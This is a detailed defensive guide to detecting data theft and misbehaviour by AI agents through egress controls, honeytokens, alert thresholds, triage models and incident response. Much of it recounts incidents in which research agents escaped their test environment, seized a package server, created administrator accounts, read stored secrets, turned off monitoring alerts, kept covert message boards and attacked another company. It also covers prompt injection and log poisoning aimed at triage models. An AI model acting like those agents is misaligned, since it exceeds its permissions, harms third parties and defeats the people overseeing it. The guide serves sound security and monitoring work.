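An owner who can set up only one of these alerts should probably choose denied connections. The blocked data has not left, so there may still be time to prevent harm. The alert also includes the destination, which the investigator can check. Harmless denials become rarer over time because staff resolve each one by adding an allowlist entry or correcting a setting. After a few weeks, a support agent with four permitted destinations should produce almost none.

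An attacker who writes an injected instruction usually doesn't know what the allowlist contains, and neither does a model that strays from its task, so their first attempts to connect may be blocked. According to Elastic, an allowlist at Hugging Face stopped the intruding agents' requests for cloud credentials before they found another way in. OpenAI's network controls had also refused a connection before its agents got out through the package server. A capable agent may try another route after a refusal, so somebody has to investigate the refusal even though the control worked.

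An alert is more useful if it identifies the program as well as the destination. When the Copilot firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change, showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The developer reviewing the change can then tell whether the command belonged there. The security team should also get a copy, because the developer may not recognise an attack.

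One denied request from an agent that reads many sites is hardly suspicious, because the model may have misremembered a web address. Denied requests to ten different destinations in a single session deserve attention. An attack that uses only permitted destinations produces no denials.

### Planted credentials and records

Security staff call a planted false credential a honeytoken. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Lance Spitzner with formalising the idea. His categories included fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest later proposed storing false passwords among the real ones, so that anyone who stole the list and tried a false password would set off an alert. Canarytokens, an online service, now supplies ready-made tokens in web addresses, documents and domain names.

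An AI agent might use a false key by mistake. The prototype in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) avoids this by keeping real credentials where only the software that runs the tools can read them, and putting false ones only in the text that the model reads. Legitimate tool calls still work, and a false key in the model's output is strong evidence of a leak. The prototype doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, though, where an agent could also put a false key. The owner should therefore search outgoing tool calls for false keys too, and set up the service that a false key appears to open so that any login attempt raises an alert. This alert works even if a thief tries the key from a machine that the owner doesn't monitor.

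A false key would not expose the theft in the running example, because the agent uses its own valid access to customer data. False customer records might. Suppose the company has a million customer records and 1,000 of them are false. An agent that reads 3,000 records at random would read three false ones on average, and the chance that it reads none is

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

An ordinary session reads only the records of the customer who wrote in, so it should never read a false one. The calculation assumes that the false records are spread evenly through whatever the agent reads. Staff would also have to leave the false records out of reports and mailings to avoid setting off the alert.

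### Building a baseline

Most of the other rules depend on knowing what is normal. *Egress Control for AI Agents* advises against guessing, because a guessed allowlist tends to be too permissive and still lack destinations the agent needs. The support company could build its baseline as follows:

1. Run the proxy in log-only mode for two weeks, so that it records every destination and blocks nothing. That covers 280,000 sessions, and a destination needed in one session out of 20,000 should appear about 14 times.
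2. Group the agents by task. An address that is normal for an agent that arranges refunds may be suspicious for one that only tracks parcels.
3. Have a person approve each destination and write down why the agents need it. Otherwise, an agent that was already compromised during the trial could put an attacker's address on the list.
4. Start refusing everything else. The guide recommends keeping the allowlist with the agent's code, so that each new entry goes through the same review as a code change.
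5. Remove any entry that no agent in the group has used for 60 days.

The proxy lets all traffic through during the trial, so the company should run the trial on agents with limited access or keep known dangerous destinations blocked throughout. The guide also singles out package registries such as npm. Agents usually need them only while someone is building software, so they rarely belong on the list of allowed destinations for deployed agents.

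Unused allowlist entries should expire because each one is a route out that nobody is watching. A supplier may also give up a domain, and somebody else may register it. Some destinations are needed only once a quarter, and those should have a named owner and a later review date. An entry that expires too early causes one refused connection and a short review.

The company should also record normal ranges for bytes sent, customer records read and hours of activity for each task. A new model or harness version can change all of these immediately. Running the new version on a few machines first shows whether the old ranges still fit.

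### Agents that browse the web

A support agent contacts the same few services all day, but an agent that researches suppliers or checks news reports may have good reason to open sites that nobody at the company has visited. A first-seen alert would go off constantly on that agent's traffic.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the network traffic of agents performing 20 kinds of task. When one of the agents, Claude Code, searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model's provider, which ran the search. When it opened a page, the traffic included new domain name lookups and downloads from the site. Browsing tasks were hard to tell apart. They sorted the tasks into five scenarios, and the 13 detection methods they tested identified the right scenario between 43% and 73% of the time. The methods most often confused general questions with assessing scientific evidence, since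 both involve searching, reading and writing an answer.

For a browsing agent, the direction and amount of traffic make a better baseline than the destinations. A research agent may often visit new sites, but it normally downloads a lot and uploads little, so a large upload to a new site is unusual. The owner can also limit what an attacker could steal by giving the browsing agent no access to private data and having it pass its findings to a second agent that can't browse. Those findings may still contain injected instructions, which is another reason to keep the second agent's allowlist short.

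### Joining the action log with the traffic record

Suppose a support session that began with a question about one parcel produces these records:

| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | Action log | Session opened for customer 48213; task: locate a parcel |
| 14:03:20 | Action log | Database tool returns 3,000 customers' records, 1.8 MB in total |
| 14:03:31 | Action log | Email tool called with one recipient, to whom the company has never written, and a 1.8 MB attachment |
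| 14:03:31 | Egress proxy | 2.4 MB sent to the mail service |

The proxy's figure is larger because email converts attachments to plain text, which makes them about a third longer. On its own, the proxy's record shows only a large upload to a permitted service, and sending a customer's photographs of a damaged parcel could produce the same record. Reading many records can be harmless if a business customer has hundreds of accounts, and new recipients are common because customers give new email addresses every day. A rule that joins these signals raises an alert only if one session reads more than, say, 20 customers' records and then sends more than 100 KB to a new recipient, a combination that will be rare in harmless sessions.

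The company needs a way to match the two records. If the harness logs in to the proxy with a different username for each session, the proxy can record which session made each connection without decrypting traffic. Otherwise, staff have to match entries by machine, time and size, which becomes unreliable when one machine runs many sessions at once.

In this example, the action log contains enough to raise the alert. The traffic record confirms that the data left and covers cases where the log is wrong. If the log showed an email of 1,840 bytes while the proxy recorded 2.4 MB, the difference would justify a separate alert. The rule should also add up records and bytes per recipient over a day, since a theft may be spread over several sessions. To prevent the loss as well as detect it, the harness would have to hold large messages to new recipients until the rule had run.

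Agents that run commands are harder to monitor, because the program that opens a connection may be several steps removed from the model's request. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs on the agent's own machine, reads the model's messages before encryption, and records the programs, files and connections that follow. It matches actions to messages using three clues: which program started which, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the message, and whether a file name or web address in the message reappears in the action. In one test, a hidden instruction made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. The software reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model classified the sequence as an attack. The software slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

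A half-second time window fails if the agent schedules a program to run an hour later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to every file and connection that an agent's action affects, so the label remains when another program opens the file. In a test, the label connected a delayed outbound connection to the exchange with the model that had caused it. The full system increased completion times by 4.5% to 8%. Both projects were tested on only a few staged cases, and neither measured how often its links were wrong. Bao and colleagues list this as an open problem, because labels that spread too freely would eventually connect everything to everything else.

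*Detecting Shadow AI* suggests a simpler combined rule for finding unapproved agents, which raises an alert when a program looks up the address of a language model service and then starts a command shell. Standard Windows logging can record both events. The rule misses agents that run inside virtual machines or containers, or entirely in the cloud.

### When data leaves through a permitted service

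An allowlist covers only part of the problem, because it controls where data goes and some permitted destinations accept any text an agent sends them. The practitioner's guide gives issue trackers, chat workspaces and customer databases as examples. Shared internal services can also be a way out, because they often have wider network access than the agents that use them. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that, in an internal evaluation, an agent escaped its isolated environment through a vulnerable package server that the allowlist permitted.

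One remedy is to inspect what the agent sends. The guide recommends searching outgoing requests for access keys, long encoded strings in fields that should hold ordinary sentences, and sudden changes in size, such as 200 KB in a call that normally carries 200 characters. The support company can run these checks in the harness, before encryption. They will miss some data, especially data that resembles ordinary writing.

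Shared services also need monitoring. A package server should have its own allowlist and connection records, and each download it makes should match an agent's request or a scheduled update. An outbound connection that matches neither should trigger an alert.

A volume limit works even when inspection fails, because it doesn't depend on recognising the data. If a customer record takes 600 bytes and a session may send no more than 50 KB, at most 83 unencoded records can leave in one session. The limit would inconvenience customers who want a long order history, so the company might send long histories through a separate, approved route.

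### Measured results for detection

Published tests show that detection can work, but the results depend heavily on the data and the kind of attack. Li and colleagues trained 13 existing methods to identify malicious runs from the direction, timing and size of encrypted traffic. Their test set had 209 runs, 20 of them malicious. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alert would have been 90.4% accurate. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

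In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) used records of tool calls, which are closer to an action log. The records come from two collections of agent sessions, RAS-Eval and ATBench, which contain attacks such as altered tool arguments, false tool results and injected instructions.

| Test | Evidence used | Attacks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
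| Li and colleagues, Deep Fingerprinting method | Shape of encrypted traffic | 85% (17 of 20) | 1.1% (2 of 189) |
| Li and colleagues, FlowLens method | Shape of encrypted traffic | 20% (4 of 20) | 0% |
| Zavrak, XGBoost on RAS-Eval | Text of tool calls and results | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, XGBoost on ATBench | Text of tool calls and results | 64.3% | 27.4% |

Much of the variation in Li and colleagues' results comes from the kind of attack. Attacks on websites produced distinctive traffic, and four methods caught nearly all of them but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its isolation, which looked like ordinary programming. In the malicious runs, the researchers openly gave the agents harmful tasks, so the test doesn't measure how well the methods would detect an agent hijacked during legitimate work. They also hid the destination addresses from the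 detectors, so an owner who knows which destinations are normal has better evidence than these methods had.

Zavrak tested how much worse a detector performs without the text. The scores are AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. One detector scored 0.64 with only the tool names, the lengths of the results and a number derived from the arguments, and 0.917 with the text. The best detector with the text scored 0.975. This loss of accuracy is a real drawback of the privacy-preserving log recommended earlier. Recording whether the recipient matches the address on file, and how many customers' records the agent read, may recover part of the loss, but Zavrak didn't test such facts.

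Changes to a single argument were the hardest to detect. In one run of the experiment, a detector caught only 37% of the 57 sessions in which the attacker had altered only a tool's input. Swapping the recipient of an otherwise normal email is one such attack, and comparing the recipient with the address on file would be a better defence than a trained detector.

Using the same tasks in training and testing can also inflate a detector's score. When Zavrak allowed this, the score without text rose from 0.64 to 0.898, because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task. Li and colleagues split the runs of each task between training and testing, so their figures may be too optimistic for tasks that were not in the training data. In RAS-Eval, all the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so a detector might partly be recognising that one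 model's style.

The false alarm rates are high for everyday use. At 7.1%, the support company would have to review about 1,400 harmless sessions a day, and Zavrak cites another detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. Zavrak's own detector also can't classify a session until it is complete, so it suits a daily review better than a live alert.

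## Setting alert thresholds and acting on an alert

Even a detector far more accurate than Zavrak's would produce mostly false alarms at the support company, because compromised sessions are so rare.

### Why most alerts are false

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that a detector's false alarm rate limits its usefulness more than its detection rate does. The base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence, which is 1 in 100,000 for compromised sessions in the running example. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare attacks are.

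Bayes' rule gives the chance that a session is compromised once it has triggered an alert. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, that chance is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of compromised sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. The formula gives 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.01), or about 0.0009. The company's 20,000 daily sessions produce about 200 false alarms and 0.18 true ones, so about one alert in 1,100 is real. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the false alarm rate.

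| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real | Daily review time, at ten minutes an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.09% | 33 hours |
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.9% | 3.4 hours |
| 0.01% | 2 | 8% | 22 minutes |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.2 | 47% | 4 minutes |

Catching more compromised sessions barely changes these shares. At a 1% false alarm rate, a detector that caught every compromised session would raise the share of alerts that are real from 0.09% to 0.10%. Halving the false alarm rate would double that share.

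An owner should also ask whether a quoted false-alarm rate is per session or per tool call. For this company, one false alarm per 100,000 sessions means one every five days, while one per 100,000 tool calls means four a day.

### The people who review the alerts

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts were false. He thought this would happen even if staff had time to check every alert, because they would learn that checking was pointless. By that standard, the share of false alerts may be too high even in the last row of the table.

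Current figures for ordinary security teams are much worse. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. It also cites studies in which analysts missed more attacks as the number of alerts rose. *CORTEX* (2025), which covers alert review by several cooperating models, cites research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false and industry reports in which 40% to 45% were.

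Part of that gap may come from whether surveys count "benign triggers" as false. Tsegai and colleagues use this term for alerts where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that company. The percentages are the share of alerts that are false, which is different from the false alarm rate. In the first row of the table, for example, the false alarm rate is 1%, but 99.9% of alerts are false.

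### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors score each session and send an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

The company can base the threshold on how many alerts its staff have time to review. Its two-week trial in log-only mode covered 280,000 sessions. If staff can review two alerts a day, the threshold should be the score that only 28 of those sessions exceeded, which gives a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. If staged attacks then score below the threshold, the company needs better signals, because lowering the threshold would make real alerts harder to find among the false ones.

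It can also work out what each discovery costs. At $10 a review, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate costs about $11,000 in staff time for every compromised session it finds. Only two of the 73 compromised sessions a year are serious, so each serious one costs about $406,000 to find. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, these costs fall to about $21 and $770. This assumes that serious sessions are no easier to detect than minor ones. But an agent that emails thousands of records should stand out more than one that reads a few it doesn't need, so a rule aimed at large thefts should find serious sessions at a lower cost.

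One threshold doesn't have to serve every response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma: acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses policies for when to respond. The support company could use three levels:

- a low score puts the session on a list for the next day's review;
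- a higher score makes the harness hold the outgoing message until someone has looked at it;
- the highest score pauses the whole session and pages the person on call.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as closely as true detections. If half of the company's false alarms come from business customers with hundreds of accounts, a separate limit for those customers could halve the false alarm rate without changing the threshold for anyone else.

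### Combining two signals

Bayes' rule is simpler with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a session is compromised are 1 to 100,000. A signal with 90% detection and a 1% false alarm rate multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. Further signals multiply them again, provided their errors are independent:

- one signal: 90 to 100,000, or about 1 to 1,100
- two signals: 8,100 to 100,000, or about 1 to 12
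- three signals: 729,000 to 100,000, or about 7 to 1

Requiring two such signals would cut the company's false alarms from 200 a day to two. But it would lower the detection rate from 90% to 81%, because an attack would have to trigger both.

Errors are often correlated, though. Suppose the first signal is a session that reads many customers' records and the second is a large outgoing email. A business customer's request for the order history of 300 accounts triggers both. If 20% of the harmless sessions that trigger the first signal also trigger the second, the company gets 40 false alarms a day instead of two, and one alert in about 250 is real instead of one in 13. If all of them trigger both, the second signal adds nothing. A second signal therefore works best when its harmless causes differ from those of the first. In this example, a recipient the company has never written to is a better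 second signal than a large email.

Datadog, a monitoring company, combines signals in this way for its own agents. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe a rule that raises an alert when a prompt looks like an attempt to extract data and a tool returns sensitive data in the same session. They limited the rule to access credentials and certain kinds of personal data, because ordinary email addresses appear in too much routine work. They treat the alert as a sign that data had a possible route out, since it doesn't prove that any left. They say a jump in an agent's running costs may support an investigation but shouldn't trigger a security alert by itself.

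### Triage by language models

The first decision about an alert, called triage, is whether to close it or pass it to someone for a closer look. Language models now do some of this work. A typical triage model receives the alert and can search the surrounding logs for related evidence, such as other activity by the same user or machine. Hugging Face used models to triage its security data in July 2026, and according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several signals exposed a break-in.

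Tsegai and colleagues tested how reliably such models triage alerts. They replayed four days of recorded company activity, including a multi-stage attack, and gave each triage system 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. The five common designs all used GPT-4.1. The best of these missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

The transcripts show that the models often closed an alert because a search found nothing, even though another search might have found evidence. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned records. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. The models also searched no harder before closing an alert than before passing it on, even though nobody may look at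 a closed alert again.

The five designs' errors were correlated. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with about nine if their errors had been independent. Passing on an alert whenever any design flagged it would have caught the other 199 attacks, but also passed on 143 harmless alerts. Requiring all five to agree would have passed on no harmless alerts, but caught only 32 attacks.

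Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which uses three agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a decision, a second challenges that decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge can ask for more searches and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on to a person. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on about 1.1% of the harmless ones. If it did as well on the support company's 200 daily false alarms, about two would reach a person.

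In the test of AIDA, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that never fired on harmless activity. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. The comparison is good evidence that separate challenge and judgement steps help, but weak evidence about how often AIDA would miss a subtler attack.

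An attacker can also mislead a triage model by placing text in the log. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this on synthetic logs with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. The text misled the model in 26.6% of cases on average without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence. For severe alerts, they recommend treating the model's output only as advice. The support company can reduce the risk further by giving its triage model the structured fields, such as the number of records and whether the recipient matches the address on file, and withholding customers' text unless a person asks for it.

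In October 2026, OpenAI described its own system, which has four layers that each use more computing power than the last. According to OpenAI, light classifiers first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A second model then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. The third layer is an investigating agent that can read the monitored agent's full history. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs before alerting a person. Because the first layer may miss unfamiliar behaviour, the second also examines a random 5% of the traffic that the first does not flag.

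An owner who rents a model can't see its internal activity, but the alert rules for outbound traffic could serve as the first layer. The random sample would help a small company less. If the support company's rules miss 7 of its 73 compromised sessions a year, a 5% sample would include one of those 7 about every three years.

OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents shows that a low alert rate is possible. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or at most about one per 10,000 sessions. Many of these came from deliberate tests, and there were no alerts at the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and the employees missed. A monitor also can't detect anything in runs it doesn't cover,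 and before the July incident OpenAI did not monitor every training and inference run that used tools.

### What to do after an alert

The response to an alert should be automatic when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, but a person should decide when a mistake would affect many customers. The table shows how this applies to the support company.

| Step | Who acts | Cost if the alert is false |
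|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm | A person, using records that a rule has gathered | About ten minutes of staff time |
| 2. Cut the network | A rule for one session; a person for all the agents | One customer waits for staff; for all the agents, about 830 customers an hour |
| 3. Revoke credentials | A rule for a session's own keys; a person for shared keys | Almost nothing for a session key; a shared mail key stops email for every agent |
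| 4. Stop related agents | A person, using a list that a rule has prepared | Up to 830 customers an hour |
| 5. Preserve evidence | A rule | A small storage bill |
| 6. Reconstruct | A person, possibly with a model's help | Hours of staff time |
| 7. Restore | A person, with a second person's approval | A longer interruption if they are too cautious |

To confirm an alert, the reviewer compares the action log with the traffic record and the customer's file. For a large email to a new address, the reviewer mainly checks whether the customer asked for it. After a severe alert, a rule should pause the session before the review starts, because the agent could otherwise keep copying records. Automatic pauses are practical only if the threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms rare. They would interrupt 200 harmless sessions a day at a 1% false alarm rate, but about 73 a year at a rate of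 1 in 100,000.

Cutting the network means refusing the session's connections at the egress proxy and blocking the agent's access to internal services. The log recorder needs to keep its own route to the log account, or the cut will also stop the logging. If the agent can run commands, the machine should stay switched on, since its memory may contain evidence that a restart would erase.

Cutting off the agent's network access doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key elsewhere, so the company must also cancel every key the log lists for the session and any secret in the text the agent read. Cancelling the known keys isn't enough if the agent can make new ones, as OpenAI's agents could with the signing key they had found. Agents may also leave accounts behind. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

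Related agents share a key or a tool server with the compromised one, or have read the same malicious text. For the support company, searching the log for the same attachment would produce the list. This step can take a long time without a good inventory. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the break-in, but it then found another version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools to stop runs across the company by type of work, agent or evaluation task.

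A rule can preserve evidence as soon as the alert goes out by placing legal holds on the session's records and copying the machine's disk. This has to happen before anyone rebuilds the machine. Saved files can also reveal victims the owner doesn't know about. OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face because they found its credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account.

Reconstructing the incident establishes what the agent did, whose data left and what misled the agent. The company needs to know this to warn customers and restore service safely. Restoring service too early can lead to a repeat of the incident. OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 6 July after agents had taken control of it, and resumed its hacking tests the next day. Within minutes of midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the known flaw, but the agents found a different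 one. The leaders responsible for incident response had also not understood the significance of the agents' message board. Whoever approves a restart should therefore be able to explain both how the agents got in and why they acted as they did.

Even a justified stop can delay work for days. After a model reached the internet from a training run in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The stop also has to work, and the kill switch failed in that incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The agent must not be able to reach the alert system either. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had turned off alerts in one of its monitoring systems, according to Ghaffary's *Agents turned off alerts,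 weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026).

### OpenAI's response targets

After the July incident, OpenAI set targets for alerts from the monitors that examine its models' reasoning and actions:

- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
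- If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert. By October, its system could pause affected work in critical cases until someone investigated, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

The third target matters most because it changes what happens when staff are unsure. It would also have required a pause after the 27 June alert, had that alert counted as severe, because responders had traced it to real activity. The target makes sense only if severe alerts are rare and usually real. A company with 200 false alarms a day would constantly pause its agents, or its staff would start declaring alerts false without checking.

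The time limits suit OpenAI's research better than they suit the support company. If both 30-minute periods ran in full, an agent copying 200 records a minute would copy 12,000 records. The company needs the automatic pause first, then up to 30 minutes to decide whether to release the session or go on to the next steps. Hugging Face now aims to complete the first stage faster, by paging a responder within minutes of a severe signal on any day of the week.

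Somebody also needs the authority to act on an alert. OpenAI plans to decide in advance who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. At the support company, the person on call should be able to stop every agent without asking a manager, because waiting for approval at 3 a.m. would use up much of the 30 minutes.

### A self-hosted model for analysing the log

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents. Its staff used language models to put the events in order, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

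Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log by sending it to commercial models over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own machines. The company advises others to have a capable model of this kind vetted and ready before an incident, so that safety filters don't lock them out in the middle of an investigation, and so that the log's attack data and references to stolen credentials don't have to leave the company.

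A support session has only 20 tool calls, so a person can read the whole record without a model. The advice is more useful to owners of coding agents, which may run thousands of commands in one attack. A small model may be enough for some of the work. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, AIDA performed almost as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, but triaging single alerts is easier than reconstructing a long attack.

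Vetting the model should include a test on the log of a staged attack whose sequence of events staff already know. The model should work on a copy of the log, on a machine with no outbound access, because the attacker's text in the log could mislead it too. Staff should check the model's timeline against the original records before they cancel keys or notify customers based on it.

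## How quickly real incidents were detected in 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of detection because Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published dated records of it. OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May but didn't learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack. All times below are in UTC.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

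OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May. OpenAI says that around the same time, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. The company doesn't say what the team did about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the episode among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

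OpenAI kept training new models in the same environment. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. He says OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, about two weeks after the internal team's observation. That model could read the messages earlier agents had left, and it appears to be the research model that later led the break-in. If OpenAI had closed the message board and the route to the internet in late May, the model might not have learned to use them.

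The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected a port sweep (a search across a network for services that respond). Agents had gained administrator rights on the package server the evening before. The responders correctly traced the sweep to a hacking test, but the on-call staff let the test continue. The sweep may have looked harmless because hacking was expected during the test.

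The agents kept control of the server for another week, until their activity crashed it late on 4 July. Staff restoring it the next day found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that let agents run commands. They opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, almost nine days after the takeover. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

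A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after staff opened the incident. At 12:56 that day, it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Denied connections like these deserve a follow-up, but OpenAI's report mentions no alert about them. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight.

### How the companies made the connection

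Hugging Face had little chance of noticing the attack in the first two days. The earliest action its investigators recovered dates from 02:28 on 9 July, but the agents were then working mainly from an outside machine. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's production machines at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's technical report. The alerts were rated too low in severity, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face had earlier said that correlating signals had exposed the break-in, which is consistent with this account if the correlation came late. The company later began paging staff on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

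The security team cut the attackers' network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recovered action was at 14:14. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, but neither company linked the attack to OpenAI. (Willison lists this contact under 16 July.)

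At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity calls on its own systems. Agents had first obtained administrator rights on the rebuilt package server six days earlier. Responders began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime:

- at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors;
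- at 15:59, they took full control of a machine that ran the package server;
- at 16:48, they created a new administrator account.

The alert therefore came early enough to prevent some serious damage, but the response didn't.

OpenAI connected its investigation to Hugging Face's on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its responders had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI was investigating. If the companies had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have connected the investigations before the agents broke into OpenAI's cloud systems. That depends on whether Hugging Face had found the server's name by then, which OpenAI's account does not specify.

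### The three delays

The time an owner takes to deal with an incident has three parts: the delay until the first signal, the delay until somebody recognises that the activity has to stop, and the delay until it stops.

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | 26 May: agents first reach the internet through the package server | 11 July, 04:38: agents first extract internal data |
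| First signal | Around the same time | During the attack |
| Signal to recognition | About 54 days | Probably most of the 58 hours |
| Recognition to containment | About a day for the hacking tests; ten days for the last version of the research model | Over by 14:14 on 13 July |
| Total | 55 days until the tests were blocked | About 58 hours |

At OpenAI, recognition took by far the longest. Staff recognised part of the problem on 5 July, when they found the takeover of the package server, and contained that part within hours. But they treated it as a flaw in one server, and the agents still tended to look for ways out of the test and to leave one another messages.

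The result depends on the starting point. Measuring from the activity before the first theft of data from Hugging Face is the better way to judge detection. The port sweep, the takeover and the July attack all involved agents taking the same hacking test and using the package server, so each warning was a chance to stop what followed. OpenAI could argue that some of the earlier activity was separate, since it has found no evidence connecting one group of internet requests in May to the July break-in. Measured from the theft, the longest delay was the more than eight days before OpenAI's first signal. Staff began stopping the tests within six hours of that signal.

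Hugging Face's longest delay was probably also in recognizing the incident, since its tools were producing signals before its staff understood them. Noze's summary doesn't give the time of the first signal, so exactly how long staff took to recognize the incident after that is uncertain.

The comparison with OpenAI's 55 days is also imperfect, because OpenAI had a harder problem. Hugging Face had to detect an intruder with no right to be in its internal systems, while OpenAI had to distinguish hacking it had asked for from hacking it hadn't. Most owners of agents are in OpenAI's position, because their agents have permission to be in the systems they use and the owners must judge whether a particular action belongs to the task.

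### What investigators learned from 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Noze gives the number for each day:

| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

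By the end of 11 July, their first day in Hugging Face's production systems, the agents had carried out 71% of the recovered actions. At 22:43 that night, 18 hours after the first data theft, they used a stolen credential to gain administrator access across several internal clusters (groups of machines managed together). A daily review of alerts could easily have come too late to prevent them from gaining that access.

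Much of the evidence came from the attackers' own logs. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine while fighting the intrusion. They matched these logs to commands and then to Hugging Face's platform records. Hugging Face was lucky to find the logs. An intruder that deleted them would have left much less evidence, so an owner shouldn't plan on having them.

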